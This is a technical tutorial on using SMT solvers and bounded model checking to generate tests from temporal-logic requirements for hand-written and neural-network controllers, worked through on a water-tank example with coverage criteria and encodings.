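# Generating tests for learned controllers from temporal-logic requirements with SMT solvers

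## What the solver is asked to find

Test generation from temporal-logic requirements looks for inputs that drive a control system into a failure, or into a situation that an engineer wants to see it handle. The engineer writes one formula for the requirement, which describes behaviour over time, and another for how the system moves from one moment to the next. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then works on the two formulas together, and any values it finds are used as the test.

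The method developed around controllers that people write as rules, but many controllers are now trained, usually as neural networks. The requirement and the search plan stay the same for these learned controllers. Much of the difficulty comes from the formula that describes the controller, which does change.

### The loop, and what a tester can choose

A controller acts on a system called the plant, such as a boiler or a car on a road. Together they form a closed loop, in which the controller reads the plant's state and picks an action, the plant moves to a new state, and the controller reads again. A trace is the record of one run, with its states, inputs and actions in order.

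In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) described systems of this general kind by a set of states, an initial state and a transition relation, which links each state to every state that may come next. A plant state usually has several possible successors, because the next state also depends on things outside the loop, like the weather or a human operator.

The plant used from here on is a water tank. Its level at step k is x(k), and the level changes by the rule

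x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

Here u(k) is the amount the controller adds, or drains if negative, and w(k) is an inflow it does not control, which can be between 0 and 0.5 at each step. The level starts between 0 and 3 and must never exceed 4.5.

Somebody testing this tank can choose only the initial level x(0) and the inflow at each step, because the plant produces the later levels that the controller reads. A four-step test is therefore five numbers: x(0), w(0), w(1), w(2) and w(3). In general, a test input is some mix of an initial state, a disturbance (here, the inflow) and a reference signal, which is the target that the controller has to follow, such as the speed a driver has chosen.

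Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2019) build their framework for industrial automation on this separation in *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking*. They put everything uncertain about the plant, typically operator commands and random equipment behaviour, into separate variables and leave both models otherwise deterministic. A test case is then a table with one value per variable per step, which determines the rest of the trace. The result is checked against the temporal requirement, so nobody has to write down the expected output of each test. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses very similar ingredients for learned controllers. It defines a "neural feedback system" by its initial states, the admissible perturbations, a network as controller, a time horizon and the unsafe states at each step.

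An open-loop version of the problem leaves out the plant and lets the controller's inputs take any values. This version is simpler, but some of the input sequences it finds are ones no real plant would produce. It also cannot express many safety requirements because, as Buzhinsky and Vyatkin note, they refer to quantities in the plant and not to the controller's own inputs and outputs.

### Requirements as formulas

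Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of states in discrete steps. Its basic statements are true or false in each state. On top of the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies" it has operators for time, of which two do most of the work here: G for "always" and F for "eventually". (X, "in the next state", and U, "until", complete the usual set.) The tank's requirement, that the level never exceeds 4.5, becomes

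G (x ≤ 4.5).

A second requirement might be that whenever the level stands at 3 or more, it later falls below 3:

G (x ≥ 3 → F (x < 3)).

These are instances of the two kinds of property Pnueli singled out, invariance and eventuality. He illustrated eventuality with an operating system that must eventually grant each request.

One bad state refutes the first formula, but no finite recording can refute the second, because the level could still fall after the recording stops. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin therefore turn each finite test into an infinite run by repeating it from its beginning forever. The alternative is to put a deadline in the requirement.

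Signal temporal logic, or STL, provides deadlines, and it works on real-valued signals. Its basic statements compare a number with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example from circuit design. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger switches on, x must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. With F≤600 for "at some moment in the next 600 units", G≤300 for "throughout the next 300" and ↑ for the moment of switching on, this is

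G ( |x| < 6 ∧ ( ↑trigger → F≤600 G≤300 ( |x| < 1 ) ) ).

The two-sentence English version does not make clear whether the 300 units must fit inside the 600. Under the formula, the 300 units only have to start within the 600.

STL can also assign a trace a robustness value, a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Its size measures the distance to the boundary between satisfaction and violation. For G (x ≤ 4.5), it is the smallest value of 4.5 − x(k) along the trace. A run through the levels 1, 2.2, 3.4 and 2.6 has robustness 1.1, and a run that peaks at 4.7 has robustness −0.2. This differs from the usual meaning of "robustness" in work on neural networks, which is that small changes to an input do not change the output much.

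Checking a given trace against a formula like these is fairly routine, and Maler and Ničković describe a tool that does it for simulated circuits. Getting the right trace takes longer. They report that simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit's behavior can take hours or days, which limits how many random inputs can be tried. An SMT solver works in the opposite direction, from the formula to a trace.

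### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. The older satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether a formula whose variables can only be true or false is true for some choice of their values. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic or other material with its own rules, called "theories".

Take two real numbers a and b, and these conditions:

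a ≤ 3, 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5, a + b > 3.2, and (a ≤ 1 or a ≥ 2.8).

The solver returns "sat" with a satisfying assignment, such as a = 3 and b = 0.4. If the third condition were a + b > 3.5 instead, the solver would return "unsat", meaning that none of the infinitely many pairs of values satisfies all the conditions.

The "or" is the main source of the solver's work. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the standard method. The solver first replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and lets a SAT procedure choose among the cases. If the SAT procedure picks a ≤ 1, a second component, which handles only arithmetic, finds that a ≤ 1, b ≤ 0.5 and a + b > 3.2 cannot hold together, and adds that fact to the formula as a new constraint. The SAT procedure then has to try a ≥ 2.8, which can hold together with the other two inequalities.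 One "or" gives two cases, but n independent ones give up to 2ⁿ, and a solver's speed depends on how many of them it can rule out without checking them individually.

The same article shows how an assignment becomes a test. Its example is a short program that computes the greatest common divisor. A formula describes the path on which the program's loop runs exactly twice, and a solver finds values for every variable on that path, including the inputs, 2 and 4. Running the program on these inputs does take it through the loop twice.

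The theory the engineer picks affects which errors the solver finds. In ordinary arithmetic, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ is a large positive number, but in the 32-bit integers of Java or C it wraps round to a negative one. A solver that reasons about bit-vectors, which are fixed-width strings of bits, finds this overflow error, which a solver for ordinary integers would miss.

To look for a violation, one negates the requirement and asks the solver for a solution. This also works for neural components, such as the barrier certificate in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026). A barrier certificate is a function, here a trained network, whose properties, if they hold, show that a system stays safe. The solver receives the negation of these properties. If it returns "sat", it also gives a point where the certificate fails, which is used in further training, and if it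 returns "unsat", the certificate holds over the model's whole state space.

Bounded model checking adds time to these formulas by giving each moment its own copy of the state variables. For a fixed number of steps k, the copies are s₀ to sₖ, and the formula is I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ), where I describes the initial states and T is the transition relation. This copying is called unrolling. With the negated requirement added, the formula has a solution exactly when a violation of that length exists. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, introduced the technique with a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts but has a planted error, so that each shift feeds in a 1 instead of a 0. The paper unrolls T twice and requires that the register never be empty and that the last state lead back to an earlier one, so that three states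 can represent an endless run. Setting every bit to 1 in all three states satisfies the formula and gives the complete faulty run. The paper used a SAT procedure, but Barrett and Tinelli's survey *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* lists bounded model checking among the applications that now run on SMT solvers, which can handle real-valued levels and flows. An "unsat" result at depth k does not rule out violations in longer runs, so users raise k and try again. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, by Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006), points out that a simple binary counter needs exponentially many copies to cover all its behaviour.

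### Rules and weights

The transition relation T has to include the controller, and here the two kinds of controller part ways.

An engineer who writes a controller by hand writes guards (conditions such as "if the level is below 3"), modes (filling, holding, draining) and assignments that set the outputs. The hand-written controller for the tank has a single guard:

u = 1 if x < 3, and u = −1 otherwise.

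This controller is almost a formula already. Either x < 3 and the next level is x + 1 + w, or x ≥ 3 and the next level is x − 1 + w. A person thought of each case and could name it, and a tester can reasonably want one test for each. Starting from x(0) = 1 with an inflow of 0.2 at every step, the controller produces the run 1, 2.2, 3.4, 2.6 used above.

The learned controller computes

u = 1 − ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3),

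where ReLU(z) is max(0, z), the function that many neural networks apply at each of their units. It is a complete network, though a tiny one, with one input, two hidden units and one output. At x = 2.5 the first ReLU gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so u = 0.5. No training run produced these particular numbers. They stand in for the result of one, and they are few enough to follow with a pencil, whereas a network in real use may have many thousands. From the same start and with the same inflow, the first levels are 1, 2.2 and 3.2, close to what the hand-written rule gives.

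The second formula does not state its cases explicitly. Each ReLU is either active (its input is positive) or inactive, which divides the formula into pieces, and on each piece u is a straight line in x. The weights determine the boundaries between the pieces. In a trained network, nobody chose those boundaries to separate filling from draining, and an engineer cannot tell from the weights which piece handles a nearly full tank. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list this opacity among the well-known weaknesses that make learned robot policies hard to trust, along with poor behaviour in unfamiliar situations and sensitivity to adversarial inputs, and they turn to formal methods to address these weaknesses.

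Some requirements can be checked on the network alone, with a single evaluation. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call such checks step-wise, and give the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead. The tank's requirement limits the level but not any single u, so the formula has to contain the tank, the network and several steps of both. The controller's earlier actions help determine which levels it meets later, and small errors can add up. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every single step and still end in a safety violation over a long run.

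### Where the work is published

Work on test generation for learned controllers is spread across four fields, which rarely use that name and have different terms for much the same object.

Model-based testing derives tests from a model of the system. A standard device is the "never claim", which states that the wanted behaviour never occurs, so that a counterexample to it is the wanted test. In bounded model checking, the same trace is just called a counterexample. The two fields overlap considerably. *Compositional Test Generation of Industrial Synchronous Systems* (2021) obtained most of its test cases by running the bounded model checker in Kind 2, with Z3 as the SMT solver, on statements expected to be false. Neural-network verification mostly aims at proofs and yields a counterexample when a proof fails. Falsification is the search for a violating input by any method, including simulation.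 As Manganaris and colleagues stress, a falsification search that finds no violation guarantees nothing.

Marzari and colleagues call the literature conceptually fragmented, and their survey shows the gap between these fields. Their table of verification tools for learned policies has only three multi-step entries, which use control theory, runtime monitoring and temporal logic over an abstracted policy. The tools in the table that use SMT or mixed-integer solving, Marabou and NeuralSAT, are step-wise. Anyone who wants a solver to produce a whole test sequence for a network in a loop therefore has to combine techniques from several sources.

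Most of those parts are older than the networks. Pnueli brought temporal logic to programs in 1977, and people began to use SMT solvers inside theorem provers in the late 1970s. Bounded model checking dates from 1999. Zhao, Krogh and Hubbard published *Generating test inputs for embedded control systems* in 2003, and Maler and Ničković introduced STL a year later. De Moura and Bjørner presented Z3 in 2008. Fraser, Wotawa and Ammann surveyed more than a decade of testing with model checkers in 2009. In 2010, Donzé and Maler described robust satisfaction for real-valued signals, and much of today's falsification builds on that work. A 2015 study of a cart-pole controller put a neural network into an unrolled formula. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver procedure designed for ReLU networks, in 2017, and Wu and colleagues described the current version of its successor, Marabou,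 in 2024.

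## From a requirement to a set of test objectives

A tester can negate the requirement, so that every solution the solver finds is a run that violates it. The tester can also choose a situation worth testing and use the solver to find a run that reaches it, whether or not that run violates the requirement.

### Never claims

For the tank, the negation of G (x ≤ 4.5) is F (x > 4.5). With the hand-written controller, the solver returns "unsat" however many steps the tester allows. When the level is below 3, the controller adds 1 and the inflow adds at most 0.5, so the next level is below 4.5. When the level is 3 or higher, the controller drains 1, so the level falls by at least 0.5.

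This is reassuring about the model, but it gives the tester no test to run. The real valve may stick and the compiled code may differ from the formula, so an engineer will still want to watch the real controller handle a nearly full tank. A test objective is a condition on runs that a test should bring about, such as "the tank is nearly full". To reach this objective, the tester uses the solver to refute a never claim (also called a trap property), in this case that the tank never gets nearly full.

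Take "nearly full" to mean a level of 4 or more. The never claim is then G (x < 4), and for a single step the solver receives these conditions:

0 ≤ x(0) ≤ 3, 0 ≤ w(0) ≤ 0.5, x(1) ≥ 4, and
either x(0) < 3 and x(1) = x(0) + 1 + w(0),
or x(0) ≥ 3 and x(1) = x(0) − 1 + w(0).

One solution is x(0) = 2.9, w(0) = 0.5 and x(1) = 4.4. The first two values are the test, and the third is a prediction that the tester can compare with the real tank's behavior. An "unsat" result at every depth would have meant that the controller never lets the tank get that full.

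Buzhinsky and Vyatkin's tool automatically generates never claims. For each value that a plant or controller variable could take, it generates a claim that the variable never takes that value. For each part of a requirement that contains no temporal operator, it generates two claims, one that the part is never true and one that it is never false. One counterexample often reaches several objectives, so the tool removes those from the list before it calls the model checker again. For a model of an elevator with 15 floors, the result was 59 tests with 1,428 steps in total.

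To measure how much such a suite catches, the paper also checks it against requirements known to be false. The suite misses a false requirement if every test satisfies it. On the elevators, the tests missed at most three of the 24 to 60 false requirements. On a pick-and-place robot, they missed between a third and a half. A suite can produce every value of every variable without producing the particular order of events that breaks a requirement, and the paper recommends using its method alongside others.

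Some current tools use the solver for both verification and test generation. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that takes a C program and a specification and returns a verdict. If the specification is a coverage specification, the verifier returns a set of test cases instead.

### Triggers and vacuous passes

Many requirements have the form "always, if φ then ψ", or G (φ → ψ). In *Chaining Test Cases for Reactive System Testing*, Schrammel, Melham and Kroening (2013) use φ as the test objective and ψ as the expected result, so generating a test requires only φ.

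The tank's second requirement, with a deadline added, has this form. Whenever the level stands at 3 or more, it must fall below 3 within three steps:

G (x ≥ 3 → F≤3 (x < 3)).

Suppose a tester starts with an empty tank and no inflow, and runs two steps. The levels are 0, 1 and 2. The requirement holds on this run only because the level never reached 3. Such a pass is called vacuous, and it gives no evidence about what the controller does when it should drain. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) give an example from aviation in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*. When the autopilot engages, the flight director, a display that guides the pilot, must come on. A test that leaves the autopilot off throughout satisfies this requirement without testing the flight director.

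The remedy is to make φ an objective and continue the run until the deadline for ψ. For the tank, the tester refutes G (x < 3) and adds three more steps. Starting at 2.9 with an inflow of 0.5 at every step, the levels are 2.9, 4.4, 3.9, 3.4 and 2.9, so the level falls below 3 again on the last step that the deadline allows. Stopping early would bring back a milder form of the same problem. Whalen and colleagues interpret LTL on finite runs so that a formula holds if all the evidence so far supports it, and under one version of their "next" operator, any formula is true of the step after the last.

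Adding ψ to the query would be a mistake, because the solver could then return only runs on which the controller behaves properly.

### Covering each condition

A requirement's trigger may have several conditions, and one test that makes them all true does not show that each of them matters. Programmers of safety-critical software have the same problem with the decisions in their code, and they usually address it with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, the tests must make each condition in a decision both true and false, and must show that it can change the outcome by itself.

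The strictest version needs, for every condition, a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and give opposite outcomes. Lee and Nam (2025), in *EQ-Robin*, work through the decision (a ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ d) ∨ e, where six tests are enough for the five conditions. In their suite, the pair for a is a test with a, b and d true and c and e false, and the same test with a false. If the physical system cannot produce the second combination, the suite no longer covers a. Their tool then rearranges the decision into equivalent forms until it finds six tests that can all be run. If the solver's formula includes a correct model of the plant, the solver never generates an impossible combination.

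Whalen and colleagues apply MC/DC to the requirement instead of the code, and call the resulting criterion unique-first-cause coverage. Unlike in MC/DC for code, they look only for runs on which the requirement is true, since the finished system should always satisfy it. Because a requirement describes a whole run, they also have to define when a condition is responsible for making it true. In F (a ∨ b), if a first becomes true at step 2 and b at step 5, then a is the unique first cause, because the formula was already satisfied before step 5.

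For each operator they give a rule that turns a requirement into a list of objectives:

- To show that B matters in A ∧ B, keep A true. To show that it matters in A ∨ B, keep A false.
- To show that a condition a matters in F (A), find a run that satisfies ¬A U a′, where a′ is a case in which A is true because of a. A is false until that case arises.
- For G (A), find a run that satisfies A U (a′ ∧ G (A)). A holds throughout, and at some moment it holds only because of a.

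Here is another requirement for the tank. When the level is at least 3 and the inflow at least 0.4, the next level must be below 4:

G ((x ≥ 3 ∧ w ≥ 0.4) → X (x < 4)).

An implication is true if its left side is false or its right side is true, so at every step at least one of three conditions must hold: the level is below 3, the inflow is below 0.4, or the next level is below 4. The rules give one objective for each condition, a step at which only that condition is true.

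For only the low level to keep the requirement true, the inflow must be at least 0.4 and the next level at least 4. The earlier test, x(0) = 2.9 and w(0) = 0.5, meets these conditions. It would also expose the mistake if someone had written 2.5 instead of 3 in the requirement. For only the next level to keep the requirement true, x(0) = 3 and w(0) = 0.4 works, since the tank then drains to 2.4. The remaining objective needs a level of at least 3, an inflow below 0.4 and a next level of at least 4. This can't happen with the hand-written controller, which drains the tank whenever the level is 3 or more, so the solver returns "unsat".

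In a follow-up with the same main title, *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Staats, Whalen and colleagues used four avionics systems to check whether tests like these find more faults. For each system they made 600 mutants, which are copies with a single planted fault, such as a changed operator or a swapped variable. They compared three coverage criteria. The first requires at least one test for each requirement on which it holds, and the second requires that the test also trigger the requirement. The third is unique-first-cause coverage. For each suite they also drew random tests with about the same total number of steps. The table gives the average share of mutants that each kind of suite detected. Its random suites are the ones matched in size to the unique-first-cause suites.

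| System | Requirement holds | Requirement triggered | Unique first cause | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWM 1 | 77.8% | 78.6% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| DWM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Latctl | 17.1% | 59.0% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| Vertmax | 22.4% | 46.9% | 81.5% | 72.2% |

Unique-first-cause coverage beat random testing on three of the four systems, by about 3 to 9 percentage points. Test suites for the two weaker criteria mostly detected fewer mutants than random suites of the same size. On Latctl, tests that merely satisfied each requirement detected 17.1% of the mutants, while random tests detected 49.8%. Staats and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which does not account for whether a test is realistic and tends to return the simplest run that meets the criterion. Triggering φ is therefore necessary, but I would not treat it as sufficient on these figures.

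An earlier study by the same group compared unique-first-cause coverage with MC/DC on the model of the system. The MC/DC tests, which were built from the system's own structure, generally found more faults, though often only slightly more. The guards of a hand-written controller are therefore also a source of good test objectives.

### Several objectives in one test

A list of objectives can lead to many tests, each with its own starting state. Resetting a simulator after every test hardly matters, but resetting a real machine can take a lot of time. Schrammel and colleagues therefore look for a test case chain, a single run that reaches all the objectives in as few steps as possible.

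This is easy to do by hand for the tank. If the level starts at 2.9 and the inflow is 0.5 on both steps, the levels are 2.9, 4.4 and 3.9. The first step fills the tank past 4 from a level below 3. On the second step the controller drains the tank, and a level above 3 with a high inflow leads to a next level below 4. These two steps reach every objective so far that the hand-written controller allows.

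For larger systems the method has three stages. The tool first computes, for each pair of objectives, the fewest steps from some state that meets one to some state that meets the other. A travelling salesman solver, which finds the shortest tour through a set of places, then uses these step counts as distances to choose the order of the objectives. A final query, in the style of bounded model checking, computes the inputs that visit them in that order. The paper's example is a cruise controller with four requirements, such as "if cruise control is on and the driver brakes, it disengages". A chain of nine inputs covers all four and returns the car to standstill with cruise control off.

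The map can be misleading because many states may meet the same objective, and the run may reach one from which the next objective is not close. The tool repairs such a broken chain by allowing more steps between the two objectives, but the chain is then no longer guaranteed to be the shortest.

Schrammel and colleagues compared their tool, ChainCover, with three others on twelve benchmarks, mostly from the car industry. ChainCover found a single chain for every benchmark. For a car alarm with 16 requirements, it took 34 seconds and produced a chain of 71 steps. FShell, another generator based on bounded model checking, took 690 seconds and produced three tests with 81 steps in total. Random testing and KLEE, which explores program paths one by one, had not reached every objective after an hour. For a robot arm with 18 requirements, however, random testing covered all of them in 0.62 seconds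 with 160 steps, while ChainCover took 427 seconds to produce a chain of 84 steps. FShell found a shorter solution than either, with 55 steps. Using a solver seems worthwhile when an objective requires a long, specific sequence of inputs, but not when almost any sequence will do.

The team obtained the alarm result only after reducing the timer constants, because the original timers counted too many steps for the benchmark to be tractable.

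### Tests that react

All these tests are fixed lists of inputs, which work only if the system responds as the model predicts. The inflow to a physical tank may be rain, so a tester cannot set it to 0.5 units for the next step. A requirement may also not specify exactly when the controller must respond, so two correct controllers can behave differently.

*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey et al., 2018) illustrates this with a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. A camera must photograph any car on the farm road that races off the moment its light turns green. Testing the camera requires a car to leave at exactly that moment, but the specification says only that the light eventually turns green. The test therefore reacts to the lights. It keeps the farm road empty until the highway has a green light, then puts a car at the crossing,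 and sends the car off as soon as the farm road's light turns green. If the camera signal is stuck at "off", this test leads to a violation with every controller that is otherwise correct.

They compute such a strategy by treating the test as a game in which the tester picks the inputs and the system may respond in any way the specification permits. The strategy must win against every permitted response, which is a stronger guarantee than a satisfying assignment provides, since an assignment describes a single run of a single model. However, the computation time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, and their method handles only true-or-false signals.

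Because the strategy depends only on the specification, a team could in principle reuse it after retraining a network. The guarantee is harder to transfer to learned controllers because it covers systems that are correct except for a simple fault at an output. Bloem and colleagues justify this assumption with the hypothesis that programmers mostly write code that is close to correct, which has no obvious counterpart for training. Even with ordinary code, a strategy can miss a fault that appears only after the system has taken a certain internal path, so they generate several strategies for the same objective.

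### When the controller is a network

An objective about the level or the inflow does not refer to the controller, so it stays the same when a network replaces the rules, but the tests that reach it change. The table lists the tank's objectives with a test for each controller, where one exists.

| Objective | Hand-written controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Level reaches 4 | x(0) = 2.9, w(0) = 0.5 | x(0) = 3, w(0) = w(1) = 0.5 |
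| Level below 3, inflow at least 0.4, next level at least 4 | x(0) = 2.9, w(0) = 0.5 | none |
| Level at least 3, inflow below 0.4, next level at least 4 | none | x(0) = 3, w(0) = 0.5, w(1) = 0 |
| Level at least 3, inflow at least 0.4, next level below 4 | x(0) = 3, w(0) = 0.4 | x(0) = 3, w(0) = 0.4 |
| Controller drains (u < 0) | x(0) = 3, w(0) = 0 | none |

With the network, the old test for a nearly full tank only raises the level from 2.9 to 3.5, so the solver has to find a new test, which needs two steps instead of one. The old tests can still be worth running. For example, the two-step chain above takes the network through the levels 2.9, 3.5 and 4.5, and the last step breaks the requirement that the next level stay below 4.

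The last row of the table points to the cause. The network's output is 3 − x between 2 and 3 and x − 3 above 3, so it is never negative and the network cannot drain the tank. Above 3, the network adds more water as the level rises. Whalen and colleagues warn that tests can cover an implementation's structure well and still not reveal that functionality is missing. Here, an objective taken from the requirements reveals the missing functionality when the solver returns "unsat".

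Test objectives can also come from the controller's own structure. The hand-written controller has one guard, which gives two tests, one for each outcome. But the network applies the same multiplications and additions to every input, so a single test executes practically every line of its code. A tester therefore learns almost nothing from covering the network's lines or guards.

The best-known substitute is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active, or exceed some threshold, in at least one test. A stricter version requires each ReLU to be active in one test and inactive in another. In the network's earlier run, with an inflow of 0.2, both units are inactive at level 1, one is active at 2.2, and both are active at 3.2. These three steps cover both phases of both units. They also cover every possible combination of phases, because the fourth would require a level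 both below 2 and above 3. The run ends at 3.6 and passes the safety requirement. If it continued with the same inflow, the next two levels would be 4.4 and 6.0.

Tests can therefore cover this network fully and still miss a gross fault. The fault lies in what the network does over several steps within one phase pattern, but the criterion counts only whether the pattern has occurred. A larger network has far more patterns, and a test that reaches a new one may well be worth having, but the count alone does not show that the tests are good.

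Other criteria imitate MC/DC by treating a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. The tester needs two inputs between which the condition unit changes phase, the other units in its layer keep theirs, and the decision unit changes too. If the sign of u counts as the decision, the tank's network fails this criterion for both hidden units, because u never becomes negative. Here the stricter criterion does lead to the fault, provided that the tester investigates why no such pair of inputs exists. In a deep network the reason would usually be much less clear, because a hidden unit has no agreed meaning like "drain".

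A solver can also help reach such objectives. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") first runs the network on an ordinary input and records the phase of each unit. It then keeps most of the phases and flips one. With the phases fixed, the remaining conditions are linear, so a solver can solve them quickly. The tool DeepConcolic applies this method to neural networks. In the tank example, the first unit is active and the second inactive at a level of 2.5. Flipping the second gives the conditions x > 2 and x > 3, and x = 3.2 satisfies both.

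For an image classifier, that would be the finished test, because a tester can feed it any image. The tank starts at 3 or below, so a tester has to find an initial level and inflows that raise it to 3.2, such as a start at 2.2 with an inflow of 0.2. Any criterion that counts units has this difficulty in a closed loop. Some phases may be easy to produce in the network alone but impossible once it is connected to the plant, and a low score may then be due to the plant rather than a gap in the tests.

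Conversely, a generator may overfit to the metric or produce unrepresentative tests, which Lee and Nam list among the known risks of coverage-directed generation. Staats and colleagues saw something similar with their two weaker criteria, even though those criteria were based on the system's purpose. The phases of hidden units have no such basis, so they are probably best used to choose among tests that already reach an objective from the requirements.

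The table for the tank shows that requirement coverage, a solver and a network can be combined without new theory. The tester derives the objectives from the requirement, replaces the controller's part of the formula with the network's, and runs the solver on each objective in turn. It is harder to say how many faults such tests would find in trained controllers, because Staats and colleagues, Schrammel and colleagues, and Buzhinsky and Vyatkin all took their measurements on systems with written rules. A mutant with one wrong operator is not much like a network that has learned the wrong response to a full tank.

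Solving time is the more immediate obstacle. Every objective needs its own query at each depth the tester tries, and each query contains one copy of the controller per step. ChainCover spent more than 99% of its running time on such queries, even though its programs had at most a handful of state variables.

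## Encoding the formula and a hand-written model

A hand-written controller is the easiest case for a solver. For the tank, the whole query takes only a few lines.

### The unrolled formula

At depth k, the solver receives

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [φ]₀.

This is the unrolled model, followed by the test objective φ, rewritten as a condition on the copied variables. With the hand-written controller, and a violation of G (x ≤ 4.5) as the objective, the parts are:

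- Initial condition: 0 ≤ x(0) ≤ 3.
- Transition relation, for each step i from 0 to k − 1: 0 ≤ w(i) ≤ 0.5, and either x(i) < 3 and x(i+1) = x(i) + 1 + w(i), or x(i) ≥ 3 and x(i+1) = x(i) − 1 + w(i).
- Objective: x(0) > 4.5 or x(1) > 4.5 or … or x(k) > 4.5.

The controller's output u no longer appears, because each branch already contains its value, 1 or −1. At depth 10, the variables are 11 levels and 10 inflows. The controller adds ten choices between two branches, and the objective adds one choice among eleven levels.

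### Translating the temporal operators

That objective was easy to write out by hand. For longer requirements, a program does the translation, and it starts by moving every negation inward until it stands directly in front of a basic statement. "Not always" becomes "eventually not", and "not eventually" becomes "always not". The tank's second requirement, G (x ≥ 3 → F≤3 (x < 3)), therefore has the negation

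F (x ≥ 3 ∧ G≤3 (x ≥ 3)).

In words, the level at some moment is at least 3 and stays there for three more steps.

Now write [φ]ᵢ for "φ holds at step i". A basic statement such as x ≥ 3 becomes x(i) ≥ 3, and "and" and "or" carry over unchanged. The temporal operators follow these rules:

- [X φ]ᵢ = [φ]ᵢ₊₁
- [F φ]ᵢ = [φ]ᵢ ∨ [F φ]ᵢ₊₁
- [G φ]ᵢ = [φ]ᵢ ∧ [G φ]ᵢ₊₁
- [φ U ψ]ᵢ = [ψ]ᵢ ∨ ([φ]ᵢ ∧ [φ U ψ]ᵢ₊₁)

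Each rule separates what must be true now from what remains for the next step. For example, φ eventually holds if it holds now, or if it eventually holds from the next step on. A negated "until" needs one more operator, "release". In φ R ψ, ψ must hold up to and including the moment when φ first holds, or forever if φ never does.

Applying these rules naively repeats the same subformula many times. An encoder avoids this by giving each subformula one true-or-false variable per step and reusing it wherever the subformula recurs. The size is then the number of subformulas times the number of steps. The first encoding for bounded model checking could grow with the cube of the depth, and Biere and colleagues reduced this to linear growth. They note that for G (r → (p U q)), a common pattern in requirements, the older encoding remains at least quadratic even after every simplification of this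 kind.

Deadlines make the translation simpler. "Eventually, between a and b steps from now" is an "or" over steps i + a to i + b, and "always" over the same interval is an "and". If every temporal operator in a formula has a deadline, the formula has a horizon, the number of steps needed to determine whether it is true. A basic statement has horizon 0, "and" and "or" take the larger of their two parts' horizons, and a temporal operator with upper limit b adds b. In Maler and Ničković's circuit example, the part F≤600 G≤300 (|x| < 1) has a horizon of 900 time units. If the tank's second requirement applies only to the first ten steps, its horizon is 10 + 3 = 13. Depth 13 is then enough to find any violation, so "unsat" at that depth means the model has none.

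The solver can find a violation if the deadline for falling below 3 is two steps instead of three. It must then find three consecutive levels of at least 3. At depth 2 it returns "unsat", because such a run would have to start at exactly 3, where the controller immediately drains the tank. At depth 3 it can return x(0) = 2.9 and an inflow of 0.5 at every step. The levels are 2.9, 4.4, 3.9 and 3.4, and the last three violate the stricter requirement.

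*Bounded Reachability for Temporal Logic over Constraint Systems* (Bersani, Frigeri and colleagues, 2010) also lets a basic statement compare values from different steps. For the tank, a requirement could be that the level never rises by more than 1.5 in a single step. At step i this becomes x(i+1) − x(i) ≤ 1.5, which is no harder for the solver than the other inequalities.

The translation also works without a model, if the encoder leaves the signal's value free at every step. This is worth doing before generating any tests. Every run violates a set of requirements that contradict each other, so any input at all would look like a failing test. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, present a tool for this check and illustrate it with three requirements for an irrigation controller:

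- From any moment between 0 and 100, the flow must reach 50 litres a minute at some point 10 to 40 time units later.
- Whenever the flow reaches 50, it must drop below 5 within 10 units and stay there for another 30.
- The flow must always stay below 100.

The first two requirements cannot both hold, because the stretch of low flow lasts for an entire window in which the flow must peak again. The tool finds the contradiction in under a second and identifies these two as the cause.

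### Runs that never end

An objective without a deadline may need an infinite run. For example, a tester may want the tank to become nearly full infinitely often, written G F (x ≥ 4). As with the shift register, a finite run can represent an infinite one if it ends in a state it has already visited, because the tank's inflows between the two visits can then repeat forever.

Biere and colleagues encode this with a Boolean variable lⱼ for each step j from 1 to k, at most one of which can be true. If lⱼ is true, the last state must equal state j − 1, and step j follows step k. This gives the rules above a next step to refer to at the end of the run.

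For the tank, the solver finds such a loop at depth 3. It can set x(0) = 2.9 and the inflows to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives the levels 2.9, 4.4, 3.9 and 2.9. The last level equals the first, so l₁ is true and the run continues with 4.4. A tester can repeat this cycle as long as time allows.

If the solver chooses no loop, the encoding treats every subformula as false after step k. This is pessimistic but safe, because if the objective still comes out true, it holds however the run continues.

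When a run loops, the solver can satisfy the rule for "eventually p" even if p is never true. Biere and colleagues show this on a system with a single state that repeats forever. The rule becomes "F p holds at step 0 if p or F p holds at step 0", which the solver can satisfy by setting the variable for F p to true. "Always" does not have this problem, because its rule also requires p itself to hold.

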